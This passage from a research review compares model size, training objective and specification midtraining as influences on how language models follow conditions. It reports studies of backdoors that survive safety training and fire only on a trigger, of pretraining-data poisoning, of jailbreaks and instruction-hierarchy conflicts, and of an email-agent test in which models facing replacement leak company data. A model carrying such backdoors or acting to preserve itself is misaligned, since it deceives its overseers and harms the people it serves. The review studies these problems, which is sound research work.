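In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether larger models represent preferences better. They trained preference models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using votes to decide which answer was better. They then tested the models on other kinds of data.

Performance improved steadily with more data and larger models on adversarial tests, in which one answer reads well but contains an error or misses the question. On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 1.5B model did not improve on any of the six datasets as training went on. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72B model improved on all six. On tests of subjective preference, where people or GPT-4 had picked the answer they liked better,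 more training data did not help at any size, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B model.

Style explains part of this. Early in training, the preference model used length as a shortcut for quality. It picked the better answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more data and more parameters, the models relied less on length and formatting, as the view predicts. But some of the human and AI judges favoured longer answers, so a model that relied less on length agreed with them less often. After Wang, Lin and colleagues corrected for style, the 72B model beat the 7B model on most of the subjective tests, although extra training data still didn't help.

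These models score text without being told whose preferences to use. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, no single score can satisfy everyone, whatever the model's size. So neither the flat result on subjective preferences nor the gains on mathematics and spotting errors show whether a larger conditioned model would serve each group.

### Larger movements with the same side effects

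A model can respond strongly to a condition and still change things nobody asked it to change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured these two effects separately by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treated the four scores as coordinates in what they call a goal space. They computed the scores with simple rules, so errors by an AI judge could not affect them.

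Let s be the position of the source text, g the position the user wants and o the position of the model's output. Steering error is the distance between the goal and the output:

steering error = ‖g − o‖

This error has two parts. To separate them, let u be the direction of the requested change, (g − s) / ‖g − s‖. Miscalibration is the error along that direction, divided by the size of the requested change:

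miscalibration = |(g − o) · u| / ‖g − s‖

Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the change the model actually made:

orthogonality = ‖(g − o) − [(g − o) · u] u‖ / ‖o − s‖

Miscalibration measures doing too much or too little of what the user asked, and orthogonality measures side effects. All three measures are zero for a perfect rewrite.

For example, a text might have reading difficulty 0.2 and formality 0.3, so s = (0.2, 0.3). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so g = (0.6, 0.3). The model produces o = (0.5, 0.6), which is nearly as hard to read as requested but much more formal than requested.

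- The gap between goal and output is (0.1, −0.3), so steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
- The output falls 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The unrequested change is 0.3, and the whole movement from s to o is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

Chang and colleagues used 64 source texts with 32 goals each. They sampled the goals evenly, so unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. Each prompt asked for changes in three attributes, using words such as "slightly" or "much" to show how large each change should be.

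Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in Llama 3.1 70B, but steering error and side effects barely improved. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model on a single attempt, at 0.718. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so even this model's typical rewrite was at least 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for outputs placed at random in the goal space.

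Miscalibration can fall this far without reducing the total error because unwanted changes can grow at the same time. Suppose a model that made smaller changes had produced (0.3, 0.4) in the example above. Its steering error would also be 0.32 and its orthogonality 0.71, but its miscalibration would be 0.75. Moving from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.6) brings the text closer to the requested difficulty but adds an equal amount of unwanted formality. A larger model would produce this pattern if it made bigger changes in the same direction, with formality still changing alongside difficulty.

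The slant follows associations that are common in ordinary writing. When asked only to make text more difficult, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to change in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to change in opposite directions.

Other results suggest that the small model's main limitation is not a lack of capacity. Dropping the instruction not to change anything else, and adding advice on how to make each edit, cut Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, about as much as moving to 70B with the standard prompt did. Chang and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, the 8B model reached a median steering error of 0.404, better than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved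 in one attempt. The small model can therefore produce well-steered rewrites, but it rarely does so on the first try. Sampling also takes a lot of compute for the improvement it gives, since doubling N lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

RL made good rewrites more likely in a simpler setting. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on requests to change either the reading difficulty or the formality of a text while keeping the other the same. The table gives averages on texts that were not in the training data. These averages are not comparable with the medians above, which come from a setting with four attributes.

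| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before RL | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| RL to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| RL to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| RL to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

RL on the full steering error made the model far more responsive but made side effects slightly worse. Before RL, the model copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which it no longer did afterwards. A copy has no side effects, so the low starting value for orthogonality is a little misleading.

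Chang and colleagues also report that RL made control of the two attributes more independent. They compared orthogonality on requests that moved both attributes in the same direction with requests that moved them in opposite directions, and the difference shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But this was mainly because the same-direction requests got worse, going from 0.216 to 0.322, while the opposite-direction requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

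They compared model sizes using only prompting and applied RL only to the 8B model, so these results don't show whether the same training would remove more side effects at 70B.

### When another instruction contradicts the condition

Developers usually put their instructions in a system message and expect them to override anything the user types. The user's instructions should override text from tools, such as a web page that the model has opened. Researchers call this order the instruction hierarchy. Testing it shows whether a condition still works when other text in the context contradicts it.

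*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, with instructions that either agreed or conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.3 on average when all the instructions were in a single message, but 14.0 when a lower-priority instruction contradicted the main one. Larger models scored higher both with and without conflict, but in most families the gap between the two scores widened with size, so models improved faster at following instructions than at choosing between them. Claude 3 Haiku outscored the larger Claude 3 Sonnet on five of the nine tasks.

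Later studies disagree about the effect of size, which seems to depend on the model family. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the share of its score that a model kept after a contradictory instruction was added. In the GPT-5 family, this share rose sharply from the smallest model to the largest, which kept more than 95%. Llama models became much better at the tasks themselves from 3 to 70 billion parameters but kept nearly the same share of their score under conflict. Qwen3-30B kept a smaller share than Qwen3-4B, but this is a weak test of size because the 30B model uses only about three billion parameters for each token. However, *IHDec* (2026) also found no substantial gain with size in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters on the IHEval tasks.

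Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested whether models are more likely to follow an instruction when it is in the system message. They used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in a data format or in plain prose. They measured how often a model followed an instruction in the system message when the user asked for the opposite, then subtracted how often it followed the same instruction when both were in the user's message. A positive result means that the model followed the instruction more often when it was in the system message. In the Gemma 4 family, the result rose with model size, from −0.03 to 0.19 to 0.45. For both Llama models it was below −0.25, so placing an instruction in the system message made them less likely to follow it.

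Every model in that study followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them, so an inability to carry out the instructions doesn't explain these failures. The failures also don't show that the model lacks a representation of the conflict. A simple classifier could predict from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B which side the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from surface features of the prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised the share of responses that followed the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts by adding a single direction to the activations at one layer. So the better representation expected of larger models under this view may not be enough to make them follow a condition when something contradicts it.

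*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured the share of layers where a system message noticeably changed the activations in 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5, this share rose from 4% at 1.5B to 19% at 14B, but was only 20% at 72B. In the Llama family, it rose from 36% at 3B to 64% at 70B. OLMo-2-7B had the highest share, 69%, so family mattered more than size. The type of instruction also mattered. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona instructions changed 82% of layers on average, while safety instructions changed 9%. A small internal change can still affect behaviour, as the experiment with a single added direction shows. Even so, the strong effect of personas in large models is not good evidence that safety conditions work equally well in them.

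Larger models seem to benefit more when the prompt spells out the priority. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that Llama 8B followed the higher-priority instruction 6.8% of the time by default, and Llama 70B did so 14.2% of the time. When the system message explained the priority rule and the prompt explicitly marked the instruction that should win, the rates rose to 37.2% and 75.8%. Zhang and colleagues, however, saw little improvement when they added a short, general statement of the hierarchy to the system message. The marking may matter because the model then doesn't have to work out which instruction in the prompt has priority.

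Even strong models can become much less reliable when conditions have a more complex structure. In *IFHierBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 met all of a prompt's requirements 86.7% of the time when they formed a flat list, but 49.3% of the time with one level of nesting. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 78.7% to 42.0%. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), accuracy on coding tasks fell by 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the number of priority levels rose from 6 to 12, and by 6.8 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Neither paper compares sizes within a model family, and developers have since released stronger models.

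### Unwanted conditions

If larger models learn a conditional rule from fewer examples, they should also learn harmful rules from fewer examples. In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 23 open models on data with a small share of harmful examples. The larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour, except in the Gemma 2 family, where they learned less. One of the datasets taught a conditional rule to write safe code in 2024 and insecure code in 2025.

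Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived SFT, RL and training on adversarial prompts, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. Some of the adversarial training taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests and badly when the real trigger appeared.

Later results make the role of size less clear. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 harmful documents in the pretraining data had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Canale's backdoor experiments also suggest that whether the safety data includes the trigger may matter more than the number of parameters.

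### What survives

The best-supported part of this view is that larger models respond more strongly to a clearly stated condition, and less one-sidedly when they already favour one value. This finding is mainly about prompting, because CLASH, the persona experiments, Chang and colleagues' comparison of sizes and the tests of instruction priority all used models that developers had already trained. Released models of different sizes also differ in their training, so the gains can't be credited to size alone.

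The early finding that preference training reduces general ability less in large models than in small ones comes from training models at several sizes, and none of the later results contradicts it. The evidence that size helps a model learn a condition from few examples is less direct. WorldPM trained models to score text, and the experiments closest to conditional fine-tuning across many sizes planted harmful behaviour. Nobody has yet shown the same advantage for a desired preference by training one conditioned system on the same data across a wide range of sizes.

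Conditioned behaviour does not always become more robust as models get larger. Larger models still changed attributes that the user wanted left alone, and obedience to the system message rose with size in some model families but stayed flat in others. The gains in GPT-5 and Gemma 4 could come from training that rewards prioritising instructions correctly, which larger models may learn more easily. Zhang and colleagues make a similar suggestion about GPT-4o, whose developer had published work on training models to follow the instruction hierarchy. Size may then determine how much a model gains from suitable training, but not make up for a lack of it.

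## The view that the training objective matters more than model size

Obedience to the system message rose with size in some model families and stayed flat in others, so training may matter more than the number of parameters. One version of this idea predicts that the choice of training objective (SFT, DPO or RL) has more effect than model size on how conditioned behaviour carries over to new cases.

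A direct test of this view would vary both the objective and model size while keeping the data fixed. Most experiments vary only the objective, and changing it usually changes the data too. Most also use puzzles or mathematics, where a program can check the answer, rather than preferences.

### Why the objective could matter

Training is on-policy when the training responses come from the current version of the model, as in RL, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, as they usually do in SFT. DPO is off-policy when it uses a fixed set of preference pairs.

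The training objective affects how far training moves the model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, B and C. The model gives B 10% of the time, C 0.1% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. RL trains on answers sampled from the model, which include B a hundred times as often as C, so it mostly reinforces B. SFT on examples from a writer who always gives C will teach C. Both models end up correct, but the SFT model has changed more. A common measure of this change is the KL divergence, the average of log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] over the trained model's answers, where p is the trained model's probability and p₀ is the original model's. It is log(1/0.1) = 2.3 for a model that always answers B, and log(1/0.001) = 6.9 for one that always answers C.

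Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL does less damage than SFT to a model's existing abilities because it stays closer to the starting model. In their experiments, forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the starting model and not on the algorithm. Lambert reports that the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a much weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation.

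SFT could damage a conditioned model's ability to follow its prompt. The model would then repeat the trained behaviour even after the condition changes.

### SFT and RL under a new rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts images, on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The prompt gave the values of the face cards, which were all 10 in training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

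The rule in the prompt is a condition, though it doesn't state a preference, so this tested the models on a condition they hadn't seen in training. SFT and RL started from the same model and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of games solved, or of navigation steps that were correct, under the new rule.

| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
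| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL helped a little in the card game and more in navigation, but the damage from SFT was larger. Before SFT, the model could navigate by "left" and "right" fairly well from text, and afterwards it almost never could.

RL's gains depended partly on a checking program that marked each attempt right or wrong, after which the model could try again. With ten checks, RL raised success under the new card rule by 5.99 points, but with one check the gain was only 0.48 points. Without SFT first, every RL run on the card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling replies that the program couldn't score. After too much SFT, RL could no longer restore performance under new rules. Chu and colleagues therefore compared more SFT with RL after a limited amount of SFT.

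### Varying the rule during training

In October 2025, Lin, Sang and colleagues replied in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT's failure to generalise came from the data. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Ordinary SFT again failed under new rules in almost every case.

To find out why, they gave the models a prompt with a new rule but scored the answers by the old one. In Sokoban, the prompt might tell the model to write 1 for "up", while the scoring accepted only "up". Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, compared with 98% of normal ones, so it had learned to play but ignored the rule in the prompt. Since the rule never changed during training, the model could do well without reading it.

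Lin and colleagues then replaced the names of the moves with random words in each training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. When letters, numbers or mixed symbols stood for the moves, Qwen's success rate rose from 0% to between 84% and 92%. Under the mismatched scoring, it fell to 0%. The improvement required no change of training objective, and it is good evidence for the first view, that training on a range of conditions teaches a model to read the condition.

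Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles, so Lin and colleagues also added written reasoning to the example answers. The table compares the success rates of RL and of SFT with both changes.

| Test | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Llama, SFT | Llama, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, letters for moves | 97% | 76% | 95% | 18% |
| Sokoban, larger grid, two boxes | 40% | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Card game, face cards 11, 12, 13 | 89% | 80% | 89% | 76% |
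| Card game, five cards | 29% | 22% | 23% | 37% |

SFT did better in every comparison except Llama on five cards. But some of the RL models were weak baselines. The Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even under the training rule. Lin and colleagues also picked each model's best checkpoint by its test scores, which inflates the results for every method. More importantly, the written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task with RL. The results therefore show that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but they don't show that RL was unnecessary.

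They also tested whether SFT failed because it moved too far from the starting model, by penalising that movement. The penalty helped under new rules, but less than varying the prompts did. So in these tasks, SFT failed mainly because the rule never changed during training, and distance was at most a partial cause.

### Longer training and equal budgets

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) later moved from puzzles to mathematics. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, they trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but not much at anything else, as earlier researchers had found. With further passes, its scores in several other subjects dipped and then rose above their starting level. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions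 and from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding problems.

When Ren and colleagues kept the problems but used short human solutions of mixed quality, the coding score fell to 20.4%. The objective was the same in both cases, so whether SFT helped or hurt depended on the example answers.

Their comparison of sizes is some evidence against the view that the objective matters more than size. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same data with the same objective. The 14B model improved broadly, the 4B and 8B models improved less, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every test. Parameter count wasn't the only factor, though. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, learned much less than Qwen3-14B from reasoning about a number puzzle.

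As a side effect, the training also made the models more likely to justify answering harmful requests, for instance by reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Such reasoning appeared in 6.3% of the 14B base model's responses and 67.3% of the trained model's. It appeared in 31.0% when the training answers left out the long reasoning.

Hou and colleagues ask whether earlier comparisons gave SFT enough data. In their setup, RL generates eight answers to each question, while SFT normally trains on only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve other tasks. RL raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. SFT with one correct answer per question roughly matched RL on mathematics but scored lower on the other tasks.

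They then increased the SFT data in steps:

- With as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks.
- With about 98,000 incorrect answers as well, which matched RL's total, SFT did about as well as RL. Hou and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer can still contain useful steps.
- With the same total but a mix of sources, SFT did better than RL. In the best mix, 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

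The source of the answers mattered at smaller budgets too. Answers from the RL-trained model led to better transfer than answers from Qwen3-14B, although Qwen3-14B is the stronger model.

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and they prove a version of this for a very simple network. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the network learns all of them. With SFT, the network learns each answer in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so it fails on new problems that need a method that was rare in the data.

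Some of the difference on the other tasks may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7% and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. Random guessing would get about 10%, so the weakest models probably failed to give answers in a form the grader could read. As with Lin and colleagues' reasoning data, most of the best mix came from a model that had already been through RL.

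### Six objectives and resistance to attack

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, come closer to the question about preferences, because they look at safety and include conditional training. They fine-tuned models on harmless data about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives. Three were SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted trait during training. The others were:

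- **Conditional fine-tuning**, which is SFT with a control token that marks safe or unsafe behaviour. The token is also present in use.
- **ORPO**, which adds a term to the SFT loss that favours preferred responses over rejected ones.
- **KL-regularised fine-tuning**, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

They then measured how often five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) made each model answer harmful requests. They conclude that the objective hardly matters for safety at small scales but becomes a main influence at larger ones, where SFT and DPO make models most vulnerable. "Scale" here means the number of training tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000, not model size.

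Their own averages for Llama-3.1-8B don't show SFT and DPO faring worst. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over all token budgets, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
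| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On engineering, law and cybersecurity, all the intervals overlap. On mathematics, only ORPO does better than SFT, whose rate is lower than that of conditional fine-tuning. The KL-regularised model has the highest rate, and its interval lies entirely above SFT's.

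Averages over all budgets could hide a difference that appears only at the largest ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that SFT and DPO models became vulnerable faster as training went on. But their clearest example is a single jailbreak on models trained on mathematics, which doesn't support a general ranking of objectives.

The data also differed between objectives, although the aim was to hold it fixed. DPO and ORPO used rejected responses, some of them unsafe, conditional fine-tuning used safety labels, and inoculation prompting changed half the prompts. Only the comparison between SFT and KL-regularised fine-tuning isolates the effect of the loss, and it provides no evidence that staying close to the starting model protects against jailbreaks.

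The same comparison gave different results on a personality test, in which Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. With 400,000 tokens or more, SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting all made the models more likely to give answers that fit these traits. KL-regularised fine-tuning and ORPO caused no measurable change. So the objective can affect one kind of side effect without affecting another.

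The mathematics experiment was repeated with five models of two to nine billion parameters. At 25,000 tokens, each model's results were similar whatever the objective. By 400,000 tokens, the results had begun to group by objective instead of by model. This gives the view some support, but the five models come from four series, and only Gemma 2 appears in two sizes.

### Preferences in a new domain

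In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether preferences learned in one domain carry over to another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also trained models on answers from an engineering forum and tested them on cooking questions. They compared SFT, DPO, ORPO, KTO (which learns from single responses marked as good or bad) and two RL methods, PPO and GRPO. Another model judged whether each output was better than a human reference.

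Some researchers conclude that RL transfers better than methods that use a fixed dataset, because its performance drops less when the domain changes. The table shows the summaries' win rates when all the preference data came from Reddit.

| Method | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% |
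| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 42.8% |

With Llama, DPO loses 32 points from Reddit to news, and GRPO loses 4. DPO loses more because it does much better on Reddit, and the three methods do about equally well on news. With OLMo, GRPO loses 8 points and DPO gains 1, so the order is reversed.

RL did beat some other Llama runs on news. A second DPO run used the same preferences but differed in whether SFT came first. Its win rate was only 38.3%, and the similar KTO and ORPO runs had win rates between 35% and 51%. With OLMo, however, one ORPO run had a win rate of 54.0% on news, well ahead of both RL methods. On the forum questions, changing the domain made little difference with any method.

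Changing the data had a much larger effect. Karouzos and colleagues had a 70B model write news summaries and treated them as the preferred responses. Llama's win rate on news then rose to between 78% and 84% with every method except PPO, which reached 61.4%. Plain SFT did best. A tenth of this data worked about as well as all of it.

The order of training also mattered. SFT on news and then on Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, compared with 35.2% for the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a developer adapts a model to the new domain matters more than the objective.

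The improvement came with a loss of variety. Models trained on the generated summaries wrote almost the same thing each time, while PPO and GRPO kept more variety than DPO and ORPO. That could matter for a preference-conditioned model, which needs different responses to choose between.

### RL towards beneficial traits

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) is the largest test of whether RL on good behaviour generalises. The researchers wrote synthetic conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial that the model cited earlier is real, and a clear retraction receives a higher reward. These conversations made up 5% of the RL data. A comparison model received the same amount of RL on the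 usual data alone.

The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, cheating, safety and health advice, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model got significantly worse on 3.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then limited the special data to health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, including ones far from medicine. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the opposite experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations got better at health questions.

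They also tested whether prompts could undo the behaviour. A prompt that told the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt for a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09. Training had therefore made the model less responsive to the harmful prompt but not to the helpful one. This is more useful than general resistance to steering for a developer worried about users who type "0% harmless".

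Fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave a similar result. The model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.07 on a general set of alignment questions, while a model without RL lost 0.46. Both did much worse on one of the health tests, losing 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. But the comparison model here had received no RL, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

The trained model's higher refusal rate explains some of its gains, but not all. It refused 23.9% of the alignment prompts, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. Among prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

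The most informative control used the same special conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the special reward improved on seven, so the reward made the difference. However, the main experiments did not include a model trained by SFT on good answers to the same conversations. They show that RL with the right reward can spread good behaviour widely, but not that it works better than SFT.

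### Whether anyone has separated objective and data

Replacing SFT with RL changes the loss, but also the source and number of responses and the information the model gets about which are better. The best attempts to vary these separately suggest that the responses matter most. *Retaining by Doing* reports that SFT caused less forgetting when it used responses produced during RL. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the SFT loss and changes only where the responses come from. Training on fresh responses from the current model shortened its reasoning without reducing accuracy, while training on a fixed dataset shortened it only slightly and substantially reduced accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, also attribute RL's advantage mainly to on-policy data. Their version of SFT, which brings the training text closer to what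 the model would write, generalised better than DPO.

A model's own responses result from its training, so the separation can't be complete. In RL, the reward determines which responses become more common, and so what the model trains on next. A developer can save those responses and use them for SFT, as Hou and colleagues did, but someone has to run RL first.

For preferences, researchers have hardly begun to separate the effect of the training objective from that of other factors. Even when they use SFT and DPO to train models on the same values in matched setups, the results don't favour one method. In *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), SFT strengthened one of four values more than DPO did, but DPO strengthened another more. Earlier training can also affect such comparisons, so Liu and colleagues trained their base models with SFT on examples unrelated to the values before applying DPO.

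The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than this view makes. The training procedure as a whole, including the choice of responses, the variety of prompts and the reward, strongly affects how behaviour generalises, but the choice between SFT, DPO and RL has no consistent effect once the data is similar. The evidence comparing the objective with model size is weaker still. Ren and colleagues found a large effect of size under one objective, while most of the other experiments used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Nobody has trained the same preference-conditioned model with several objectives at several sizes, so we can't yet tell which matters more.

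## The view that models generalise better when taught the reasons first

Comparisons of SFT and RL suggest that the choice of training examples often matters more than the objective. But even well-chosen examples usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a model learns from conversations in which an assistant turns down bribes. It might learn to be honest, or only to be wary of messages about money. These rules lead to different behaviour only in situations that the training data doesn't cover. Supporters of this view conclude that a model also needs to learn why a behaviour is right, preferably before it sees the examples.

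Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this could work. If A and B are two rules that the model might learn and D is the set of examples, then

p(A | D) / p(B | D) = [p(D | A) / p(D | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

When both rules predict the examples equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the outcome depends only on which rule the model favoured beforehand. Explanations given before fine-tuning could change that starting preference. The weakness is that the examples can override it. If 20 of them are each twice as likely under B as under A, they shift the ratio towards B by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian inference, but experiments show both the benefit and the weakness.

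### Model spec midtraining

Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this idea in May 2026. It has four steps:

1. The developer writes a specification of how the model should behave and why.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents that discuss the specification.
3. The model in training learns to predict these documents as ordinary text.
4. The developer fine-tunes it with SFT on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification asks.

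The third step teaches the model the content of the specification and the reasons behind it, and the fourth teaches it to act on them.

Li and colleagues used preferences about cheese to test whether the documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In the fine-tuning chats, an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might hold these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or just out of taste. One specification attributed the preferences to valuing affordability and the other to pro-America values. The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different specification, then fine-tuned both identically on the cheese chats.

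The two models generalised differently. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which were absent from the cheese data. The second agreed more often with pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. These results held on average over four training runs. Models trained on the documents and general chat data, but not the cheese preferences, showed the values less strongly, so the cheese examples also contributed.

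However, documents that praise American products might make a model more pro-American whether or not it later learns anything about cheese. Baines and colleagues separated this direct influence from the effect that matters for the argument, which is a change in what the model learns from the examples. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, they calculated

T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

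Suppose a model picks the affordable item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with only the examples, 60% with only the documents and 80% with both. The result is 0.80 − 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.15. A positive result means that the combined effect of the two kinds of training is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, which gave twelve estimates of the interaction, one for each combination of model and value. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the interaction was 0.16 for pro-America values but −0.04 for affordability, with a confidence interval that included zero. Mistral Nemo showed the opposite pattern, with 0.01 for pro-America values and 0.20 for affordability. Each estimate came from a single training run, and Baines and colleagues had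 to reconstruct part of the data and scoring. Documents can therefore change how a model interprets examples, but in models of this size the effect is small and hard to predict.

### From conversations to agents

The results were much stronger on the email-agent test, where the model finds out that it may be replaced. Li and colleagues wrote a specification for it that explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means when the model's knowledge is limited. The specification also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were still only chats. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action, such as leaking company data.

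| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining followed by examples without written reasoning also did better than training only on examples with reasoning. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and measured misalignment of 3% and 11% after the full procedure, close to the original figures.

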